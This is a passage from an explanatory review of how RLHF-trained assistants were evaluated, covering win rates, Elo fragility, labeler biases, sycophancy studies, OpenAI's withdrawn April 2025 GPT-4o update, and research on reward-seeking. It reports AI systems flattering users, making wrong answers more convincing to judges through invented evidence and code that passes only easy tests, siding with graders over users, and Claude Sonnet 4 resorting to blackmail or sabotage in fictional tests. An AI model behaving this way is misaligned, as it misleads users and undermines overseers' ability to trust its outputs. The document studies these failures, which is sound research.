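| DROP | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
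| French to English | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column is InstructGPT. To reduce the losses, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training tries to raise:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\ln \pi_{\text{RLHF}}(x)\big].$$

This rewards the model for continuing to give high probability to GPT-3's original training text, $x$, while it learns to score well with the preference model. The constant $\gamma$, set at 27.8, controls the weight of this reward. The extra text roughly doubled the training time. Strengthening the KL penalty was a simpler remedy, but in tests on the 1.3B model, even a penalty 100 times the usual one failed to undo the losses, and it greatly reduced the preference model's scores.

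Ouyang and colleagues say they removed most of the losses, which is fair for every row except DROP without examples. On that row, mixing in pretraining text recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost. RLHF may not be the main cause, because the 175B model scored just 15.8 with supervised fine-tuning alone. The scoring may explain part of the loss. It compares the words of an answer with a short expected answer such as "25 to 44", so a model that replies in a full sentence loses points even when it is right. With examples to show the format, InstructGPT was only 2 points behind GPT-3.

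OpenAI's figures also contradict the idea that the tax shrinks as models grow. With RLHF alone and no examples, the loss on SQuAD was 7 points at 1.3B, 11 at 6B and 21 at 175B. On DROP it was 3, 8 and 14. The results may differ because most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, whereas OpenAI's largest losses came on tests where the model writes its own answer. The one test on which Anthropic's large models failed to improve was TriviaQA, which also requires written answers. Test format can't be the full explanation, though, because OpenAI's models also scored lower on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, until the researchers added pretraining text.

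The early results show that, with some care, developers could align large models with little loss in performance, not that the loss is naturally small. In 2026, Fu and colleagues were still looking for ways to teach models to refuse harmful requests without weakening their reasoning. These benchmarks also don't measure how much harmlessness reduces helpfulness, a conflict that Bai and colleagues accept as real and possibly lasting.

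### Whether good behaviour is "just another capability"

Bai and colleagues reasoned that large models can learn many skills without one harming another, and that aligned behavior seems to be one of them. This must be right in one sense, because a model that can't understand a legal contract can't explain it accurately.

OpenAI's toxicity test shows that an ability can serve more than one purpose. OpenAI had the 175B models complete 5,000 sentence openings, with and without an instruction about tone. An automatic scorer then rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1.

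| Instruction | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at being either respectful or offensive when instructed to be. Without such an instruction, the two were about equally toxic. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they follow harmful instructions.

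Bai and colleagues also point out that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can train it to be harmful by reversing the sign of the reward. OpenAI did something like this by accident in its 2019 work on GPT-2, when a bug flipped the sign and the model learned to write consistently negative text in natural language.

This supports one of the main objections to the early win rates, that beating an untuned model may show only that the new model follows instructions. For the comparison with plain GPT-3, much of the lead probably does come from that. It is a weaker objection to InstructGPT's win rate against the supervised baseline, which could already follow instructions. And following instructions is no small thing to have taught a model. Ouyang and colleagues found signs that the skill carried over to languages and tasks that were rare in the training data. When they asked in French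 for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 suggested more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story. (Asked for the same thing in Swedish, it wrote the story mostly in English. These are hand-picked examples, and the researchers did not measure how often it happened.)

A preference can also reflect the manner of an answer. Bai and colleagues tested their preference models on the 200 or so questions from 2021, and the best model chose the better answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people in another group's test. The few mistakes it made confidently all concerned honesty. In the worst case, someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. The other answer is a fluent explanation that gives the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The preference model strongly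 favoured the second. The researchers had written both answers themselves, so neither much resembled the model's training data, but the example shows that knowledge, fluency and honesty can favour different answers, while a preference records only one choice.

Bai and colleagues suggest two tests that come closer to measuring what a model is trying to do. First, a model that tries to help should do as well from a plain instruction as an ordinary model does after seeing several worked examples. RLHF closed a little less than half of the gap between plain instructions and worked examples on TruthfulQA, and much less of it on most other tests. Second, a helpful model should write correct code even when the prompt contains buggy code, instead of continuing in the same style. Their RLHF models were no better at this than the models they started from. Neither result is surprising for 2022, but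 both are less favorable than the Elo scores.

The researchers worried that their training had aligned the models only "on the surface". RLHF made the models' language more positive about every racial and religious group they tested, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models were less biased. Their gender biases closely followed those of the underlying language models.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even if every reward in training is correct, a model can learn the wrong goal when that goal calls for the same behaviour as the right one. For example, a model whose goal is to help and one whose goal is to win approval would give the same answers wherever labelers can tell good answers from bad, so they would get the same Elo scores. They would differ only in situations that the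 comparisons don't cover.

Later models make it hard to believe that good behaviour simply comes with greater ability. Claude Sonnet 4 was far more capable than anything Anthropic had in 2022, yet it sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in Kutasov and colleagues' fictional tests. In the same work, further training made this much rarer, which offers some support for Bai and colleagues. Models do seem able to learn good behaviour, but developers have to teach it and test for it separately from ability.

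### Training and testing on the same judgment

Casper and colleagues also point out that preference models learn what people approve of, which may differ from what benefits them. Researchers usually evaluate the trained assistant by asking people what they approve of, so labelers are likely to repeat the mistakes they made in training. A high win rate therefore shows that people approve of the assistant's responses, but not that the responses benefit them.

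OpenAI's check with new labelers doesn't solve the problem of missed errors, because the new labelers could also miss what the old ones did. A better check is a test with known answers, such as TruthfulQA, on which InstructGPT improved only slightly over GPT-3. Bai and colleagues also doubted that human feedback was the best way to make models honest, because labelers had missed errors.

Casper and colleagues class careless mistakes by labelers as tractable, meaning that better methods could deal with them within RLHF. They class people's inability to judge very difficult work as fundamental, because overcoming it would take a method other than RLHF. They conclude that developers should combine RLHF with other safety measures that are unlikely to fail in the same way.

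Researchers at both companies had accepted much of this in advance. Askell and colleagues wanted to establish a baseline with existing models before studying harder cases. Ouyang and colleagues argued that working on real products shows quickly which methods work, but admitted that it does not address problems that would arise only with AI more capable than people. This is a reasonable defence of the research as a first step, since it is difficult to study how models exploit human approval without first training some to seek it. But it leaves largely open how well the same method would work as models became more capable.

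### Rare failures

An average preference can hide rare but severe failures. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) treats a language model as a lottery over all the texts it might write. People may prefer model A's text to model B's more than half the time but still prefer model B overall if A sometimes fails catastrophically. For instance, a company choosing a customer-service assistant might reject one that very occasionally abuses customers, however good its other answers are.

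Rare dangerous answers would barely change a model's Elo score. A model that wins 60% of its comparisons is 70.4 points ahead of its opponent. If it began giving a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand, and lost each of those comparisons, its win rate would fall to 59.94% and its lead to 70.0 points. No study from this period could have detected such a change.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the same problem in reverse. Action A is always worth 1 to the person judging. Action B is worth 10, but the judge recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise counts it as 0. B averages 4, but A wins 60% of the comparisons. Elo scores likewise don't reflect how large a harm is.

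Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose asking people about whole systems instead. After reading a number of outputs from each of two systems, a person estimates how likely they would be to prefer one system to the other. The researchers tried this on stories by four sizes of GPT-3, along with some written by people. They expected, for example, that readers would prefer each size to the next smaller one. Their method confirmed all five of the preferences they expected, whereas averaging ratings on a five-point scale confirmed only two. (Averaged ratings are the main target of their criticism, and they discuss pairwise choices only briefly.)

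The new method lets people weigh a bad failure as heavily as they like, but only if they see it. Someone who reads 20 outputs has about a 2% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand outputs. The test also relies on the assumption that bigger versions of GPT-3 write better stories, so it checks whether the method detects capability and provides little evidence about how the method handles dangerous mistakes.

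Checking for rare failures with more comparisons of the usual kind would take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a thousand requests, a researcher needs about 3,000 answers without a single failure, and has to recognise a failure when it occurs. OpenAI's test set of 3,196 requests would have been just large enough. Red teaming looks for failures directly and is much more efficient, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in normal use. Bai and colleagues state that their scores describe average behaviour, and name the worst case as the next thing to study.

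### Whose preferences

Ouyang and colleagues say that they aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of a particular group of paid labelers, which is more careful than the references to "human values" common in alignment papers. Those preferences also reflect the instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote and the answers they gave to labelers' questions. The requests reflect what OpenAI's customers wanted, which can differ from what the users of their products want. For example, a company may want a chatbot that keeps visitors on its website for as long as possible, which the visitors may not want.

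The choice of labelers and instructions could affect a model in ways that are hard to predict. Writing in 2023, Casper and colleagues cite research that found more political bias in ChatGPT models after RLHF. They say the cause is unclear, but note that OpenAI had selected labelers partly for agreement with its researchers. They knew of no public research on how the wording of instructions affects the result. The effect may be large, judging by Anthropic's harmlessness scores of December 2022, where telling labelers to penalise evasive answers appeared to shrink the gap between two kinds of model.

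A single preference model also turns disagreement into a verdict for the majority. Suppose that 70% of labelers prefer blunt feedback on their writing and 30% prefer gentle feedback, and that the starting model gives each kind equally often. The preference model will learn to score blunt answers higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If RLHF then finds the best possible balance between that score and the KL penalty, the odds of a blunt answer become

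$$\frac{P(\text{blunt})}{P(\text{gentle})} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With a penalty of $\beta = 1$, the model would give blunt answers 70% of the time, matching the labelers. OpenAI set $\beta$ at 0.02 for InstructGPT, and at that value the formula gives almost no gentle answers. Real training stops well short of this optimum but shifts the model toward it. Casper and colleagues object that the usual method treats disagreement among labelers as random noise, when it may reflect a real difference between groups of people.

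Ouyang and colleagues propose giving more weight to labelers from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, or training models that different groups can adjust to their own values. Bai and colleagues suggest that an independent organisation with legal, ethical and cultural expertise could collect the comparisons, so that private companies wouldn't make these decisions out of public view. None of these proposals would produce a model that suits everyone, which Ouyang and colleagues consider impossible. A model adjusted to one group's values can still affect people outside the group, so someone would have to decide how much say those people get.

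## 2023 to 2026: whether preferred answers are better answers

Labelers can prefer a wrong answer, as Anthropic's 2022 results had already shown. Its labelers often chose replies with dead web links, which Bai and colleagues call probably one of the simplest falsehoods to expose, and its best preference model favoured a wrong account of US elections over an apology for not knowing. (The apology is honest but no help to anyone, so the preference is less absurd than it sounds.)

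Two examples can't show how common the problem is. In 2023, researchers began to measure which features of an answer people prefer, and how often those features cause people to miss mistakes.

### Length

Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length in 2020, which lowered their models' win rates against human-written summaries by about 5 points. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect of length in question answering and conversation. They trained 7B models with RLHF on three sets of comparisons. OpenAI had collected the first for WebGPT. The second paired answers from Stack Exchange and used upvotes to decide the winner. For the third, a model had answered requests from Anthropic's data twice, once well and once badly on purpose.

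To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers from before and after RLHF into groups 20 tokens wide, then measured how much the preference model's score rose within each group. In another experiment, they replaced the preference model with a formula that depends only on length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{\text{target length}} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when an answer is exactly as long as the target, 156 tokens for the WebGPT questions, whatever the answer says.

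| Comparisons | Average length before and after RLHF (tokens) | Share of the score gain not due to length | Win rate of RLHF over the starting model | Win rate when training rewarded only length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On the WebGPT questions, answers more than doubled in length, and the score hardly rose among answers of similar length. Training for length alone gave about the same win rates as ordinary RLHF.

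The researchers also took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On the WebGPT questions, those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training for length must have changed something else too, so the study doesn't show that RLHF only teaches a model to write more. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from padding its answers with repetition, forcing it to be more descriptive. The win rates came from OpenAI models simulating human judges, and those models may themselves favour long answers.

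The results are more damaging for preference models. When the researchers rescaled the scores during training, the WebGPT answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. The extra hundred tokens had raised the score without making the answers noticeably more likely to be preferred. When they balanced the training comparisons for length, the preference model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the model had relied mostly on length.

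### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to rate the overall quality of 900 texts, and asked others to check the same texts for ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four models and by people. The quality ratings reflected six of the ten kinds of error, and the other four were very rare. But refusals to answer lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

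The researchers then had five models write 1,500 more texts. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, for instance. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, with a reminder to use Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 of the texts themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of texts in which each group reported a factual error:

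| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the most errors in the cautious texts, where the researchers reported the fewest. Cautious texts were shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. In the authoritative texts, the researchers reported errors at about eleven times the crowdworkers' rate.

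The researchers' percentages imply that they found errors in only about 12, 6 and 14 texts, so the differences between the styles could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. But the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers is much too large to be sampling error, except for the cautious texts.

Texts that sounded more assertive also received higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, since assertiveness may be more justified in a good answer. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

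### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, went back to the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected for its 2022 assistants. Sycophancy means seeking people's approval in ways they wouldn't want, such as by agreeing with their mistakes. The researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a formula to the labelers' choices:

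$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ measures how much labelers like that feature. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it, while Anthropic's 52B preference model had predicted about 72%. A short list of features therefore predicts these labelers' choices almost as well as a very large preference model does.

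Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of a labeler's choice, though not always the best. Labelers also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so the bias toward sycophancy in the data was modest.

This bias is a particular concern for Anthropic's scores. Its labelers chose between replies to their own messages, so an agreeable reply agreed with the person judging it. OpenAI's labelers mostly judged answers to other people's requests.

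Sharma and colleagues also tested 266 common misconceptions. For each, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that endorsed it. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The preference model behind Claude 2, trained partly on the same helpfulness data, scored the persuasive reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the persuasive reply higher than a full explanation 45% of the time.

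This was a severe test because each persuasive reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts by a model instructed to agree. Results were mixed under more ordinary conditions. Using the same preference model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured. Some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

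Later work traces one form of the problem to training after pretraining. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of models from five families. Pretrained models largely kept their answers when the user objected, but every version with further training sometimes changed its answer. When the user named an alternative, most of these further-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The further training included supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, so people's choices may be only part of the cause.

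### Answers that people have no time to check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether RLHF can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, using tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program.

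The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. Readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. They judged answers from before and after RLHF, covering 250 questions for each task.

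| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of earlier judges on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, model of users' choices between chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

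Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, the judges were less accurate than chance after RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they weren't making less effort.

After RLHF, the reading model produced more believable made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests a judge was likely to try. In one example, its program passed the judge's own tests but only 27% of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the judge's tests but passed 58% of the full set.

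How far this applies to ordinary RLHF is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the preference model in the reading task never saw the passage. The model being trained saw only the beginning, and they estimate that it lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. Because it couldn't learn to answer those questions correctly, it could raise its score on them only by becoming more persuasive.

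Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used chatbot users' choices, but gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%. (An appendix to the LessWrong version gives 36% and 70%.) The newer model learned very little when they cut the passages again, so most of the improvement came from having the whole passage. Preferences tracked correctness here, since a preference model trained on people's choices made the answers much more accurate once it could check them against the passage.

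The LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They argue that developers with limited computing power often cut long texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the preference model on purpose, because real judges don't have time to check a long source either.

The critics seem right that this was an unusually bad set-up for the reading task, and the effect sizes probably don't carry over to better training. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, and the judges in that study did accept more wrong answers. The study shows what can happen when nobody providing the reward can check the work. Labelers for the early assistants could check some answers more easily than others. OpenAI's labelers could read a whole Reddit post before judging a summary, but an Anthropic labeler who asked about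 history or law would have had to look up the answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside a laboratory involved GPT-4o, then the model used in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

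The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI combined this with other changes that had each looked beneficial, such as better use of what ChatGPT remembered about a user. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse.

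Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the model. The tests suggested that users liked the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy.

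Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over these impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

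In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A single flattering answer may be pleasant, but hundreds of them make the assistant useless for advice. Choosing between two answers can't measure that cumulative effect, whether a user or a paid labeler makes the choice. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good.

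Neither post gives a win rate, so it is unclear how strongly users preferred the update. The case also doesn't show that paid labelers would have chosen it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice, but they consider it importantly different from training on the judgments of people hired to compare answers. A labeler has instructions to follow and usually less of a personal stake in the answer.

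### Experts, crowdworkers and preference models

The obvious remedy is to use more careful judges, and several recent studies suggest that expertise helps. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowdworkers judged replies to people describing their troubles. In some conversations, one crowdworker read a reply as dismissive and another read it as validating, but no two experts disagreed in that way about the same conversations. The study suggests that the crowdworkers missed nuance or paid too little attention to context.

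*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar gap in a different task, classifying texts for research. The study's 165 US crowdworkers agreed with the original human coders less often than language models did, even though the researchers had limited each task to 20 texts to prevent fatigue and had blocked copying and pasting. The crowdworkers also disagreed more about ambiguous texts. These tasks had written rules for classifying texts, so the result may not apply to a labeler choosing the better of two poems.

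*Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that groups of judges disagree a great deal about individual items, but that leaderboards with few models hide this. This can happen when one model is much better than another, because two groups can then agree on the winner even if they choose it in quite different comparisons.

Expertise isn't enough by itself, though. Wen and colleagues recruited experienced people, trained them on examples and paid them for accuracy, but RLHF still made wrong answers more convincing to them. The evaluators needed more time, or help checking the answers.

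Preference models add errors of their own. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues had ten public preference models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models' rankings differed widely, even though developers had trained them for similar purposes. The models tended to overvalue common words, and rewording the question changed their scores in ways that resembled human biases. Some gave very low scores to words for groups such as Jews and Black people. The researchers think this may be a side effect of training for harmlessness, which would fit what Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's data.

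### Models that learn what a grader rewards

Casper and colleagues objected in 2023 that ordinary comparisons can't distinguish a model that tries to help from one that tries to please its grader, the person or program that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

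*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses a programming example to show why teaching a model what its grader likes isn't enough to measure reward-seeking. If a model learns that its grader rewards one way of writing a loop and starts writing loops that way, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants the same thing.

The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on invented documents saying that the grader rewarded one behaviour while users or developers wanted another. They then measured how often the models showed each behaviour.

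They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often. Because all the versions came from one run, differences between models are unlikely to explain the change, which suggests that reinforcement learning itself can teach a model to care about the grader.

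The experiment shows that researchers can measure the problem Casper and colleagues raised as a theoretical worry, and that it occurs in a real model. It doesn't show that InstructGPT or Anthropic's early assistants were trying to please a grader. Those models were much weaker than o3 and had far less reinforcement learning, and o3's training rewarded different things. A model can learn to write long, confident answers without having any idea what a grader is.

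### Which early results hold up

Sharma and colleagues' figures allow a rough test of the early win rates. A feature that raises a reply's chance of winning from 50% to 56% is worth about 42 Elo points. Suppose that the winning model's answers always had one such feature that made them more popular but no better, and subtract 42 points from each lead:

| Comparison | Reported win rate | Win rate after subtracting 42 points |
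|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT and GPT-3 | 85% | 82% |
| InstructGPT and the supervised baseline | 73% | 68% |
| WebGPT and the top Reddit answers | 69% | 64% |
| WebGPT and its demonstrators | 56% | 50% |
| Anthropic's HH model and hired writers | 57% | 51% |

Several biases could add up to more than 42 points, or the losing answers could have been the longer or more confident ones. Still, style could explain all or nearly all of the small leads, while it would take a much stronger bias to explain the large ones.

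Tests that don't depend on labelers' tastes also support some of the large gaps. The prompted 13B model's lead of about 288 points over the 200M model fits the general pattern that larger models score higher on tests with an answer key. Anthropic's RLHF improved large models' scores on TruthfulQA, with bigger gains for bigger models, and on most of Anthropic's other tests when the prompts contained no examples. Those gains are much smaller than the Elo gains, so they confirm the direction of the improvement but not its size. InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 is reliable because people can see, without checking any facts, that one model wrote the story a customer asked for and the other didn't.

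The early scores are weakest as a measure of factual accuracy. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the supervised baseline even though OpenAI's own chart shows that it invented information more than twice as often as the baseline when it should have used only the text supplied. The later studies help explain this, because they show that a longer and more confident answer can win while containing more mistakes. A high win rate from this period is therefore poor evidence that a model was more truthful, unless the labelers had the source and time to read it.

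The comparisons with human writers are also doubtful, partly because the leads are small. Hosking and colleagues report that human-written texts received the lowest quality ratings of the five sources they tested, but this was true only among workers who had also been checking for errors, and the gap was 0.01 points on a five-point scale. Workers who only rated the texts put the human writing third. Workers also reported factual errors in 8.3% of the human-written texts, more than for any of the models, although the same study shows that such workers miss many errors. If changing the judges' task is enough to move human writers from third place to last, Anthropic's 57% win rate over hired writers can't establish that its model wrote better answers.

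## 2023 to 2026: how far an Elo score can be trusted, and what laboratories report now

Even if people always chose the better answer, an Elo score could summarise their choices badly. From 2023 onward, researchers looked for cases where Elo scoring itself produces a wrong or fragile ranking. Some of the problems they found affect only chess-style updating, which the early studies didn't use. Others affect any attempt to put models on one scale.

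### The order of the games

In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 games between two models, with the better one winning 51%, 55% or 60% of the time. They started both at 1,400 points and updated the scores after every game, as chess federations do. Then they shuffled the same results and recalculated the scores. At 60% the better model's lead was stable, but nearer to 50% the two scores kept crossing, and the worse model could finish ahead. Larger values of $K$, the constant that sets how far each game can move the scores, made them less stable.

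More games would not have helped much. At $K = 16$, each game between equal models moves the gap between them by 16 points, and recent games always count for more than old ones, so the noise never averages out. For two nearly equal models, the final gap has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{174K}$, or 53 points. A model that wins 55% of its games should lead by 35 points, so it will finish behind about one time in four, whether it plays 1,000 games or 100,000. Fitting all 1,000 results together by maximum likelihood reduces the standard error to about 11 points, and the weaker model then finishes ahead less than one time in a thousand.

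A very small $K$ causes the opposite problem. In another simulation, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time, so B should have finished about 7 points above C. With $K = 1$, averaged over 100 orderings of the games, C finished 19 points above B, probably because B had lost points directly to A, while C had not yet lost enough points to B when the games ended. With $K = 16$, B finished 8 points above C.

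Boubdir and colleagues cite Anthropic's early papers as examples of Elo scores in use, but these faults don't apply to them, because Anthropic fitted all its comparisons at once. (Averaging over at least 100 shuffled orders, the remedy that worked in the simulations, removes most of the effect of order too.)

### Preferences that go in a circle

Cycles are a problem for both methods. Suppose that labelers compare three models, and every labeler has a perfectly consistent order of preference:

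| Share of labelers | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 40% | A, then B, then C |
| 35% | B, then C, then A |
| 25% | C, then A, then B |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B 65% of the time. By the same reasoning, B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time. With 100 comparisons per pair of models, the maximum-likelihood fit puts B first, about 12 points above A and 58 above C.

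| Comparison | Actual win rate | Win rate predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 65% | 48% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| C over A | 60% | 43% |

The fit ranks B above A, although labelers prefer A to B by nearly two to one, because it has to match each model's total wins, and B has 110 to A's 105. Going round the circle in one direction, every predicted win rate is about 17 percentage points too low. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2024) separate preferences into a part that fits a ranking and a part that goes in circles, and an Elo fit keeps only the first.

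*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the same idea to language models' choices. A model can look incoherent because its choices mix several orderings, each consistent on its own. The paper proposes a way to recover these orderings from the combined data.

A single judge can also produce a cycle by changing criteria between comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds examples in which honesty decides between A and B and between C and A, while helpfulness decides between B and C. Anthropic asked its labelers for the more helpful and honest reply, so they could have switched criteria like this. But the paper constructed its cycles on purpose, so it shows only that they are possible.

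Counting cycles is also a crude way to measure inconsistency. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) defines a judge's cycle rate as the share of its sets of comparisons that contain at least one cycle. Thirty competitors form 4,060 groups of three, and a cycle in any one group is enough for the whole set to count, so a judge that is rarely inconsistent could still have a high cycle rate.

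In Anthropic's 2021 results for model size, the larger model won in all ten pairs, so there is no sign of a cycle. OpenAI's InstructGPT results are harder to check, because most of the models were compared only with the supervised baseline. The claim that labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 relies on comparing each model with that baseline, so a cycle would not have shown up. A cycle seems unlikely here, since GPT-3 often failed to attempt the request.

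### Rankings that depend on two votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose deletion would change a leaderboard's top model. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the scores. The refit confirms each change they report, although a smaller set of votes might sometimes be enough.

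Most of the data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote between two models' answers, and from related sites. Other data came from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, and from two sports.

| Comparisons | Judge | Deletions that change the leader | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
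| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Web design | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.2% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two Chatbot Arena votes were both losses by one preview version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting them moved that version above another GPT-4 preview. (The paper mostly describes it as rising from second place, but calls it the original leader in one sentence.) Upsets affect fitted scores unusually strongly because they are further from the expected result. A loss to an equally rated model is half a win less than expected, while a loss to a model rated 400 points lower is 0.91 of a win less.

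This is less serious than it sounds, because two versions of the same model were almost tied and the researchers searched 57,477 votes for the two that mattered most. The basketball result is nearly as fragile, and few people would conclude that basketball scores are meaningless. A sensible reader would treat the two models as tied and ignore which came first. Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is less fragile because it has expert judges and better questions. That may be part of the reason, but the gap between its top two models, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, was probably larger, and the researchers also found that fragility depends on the size of the gap.

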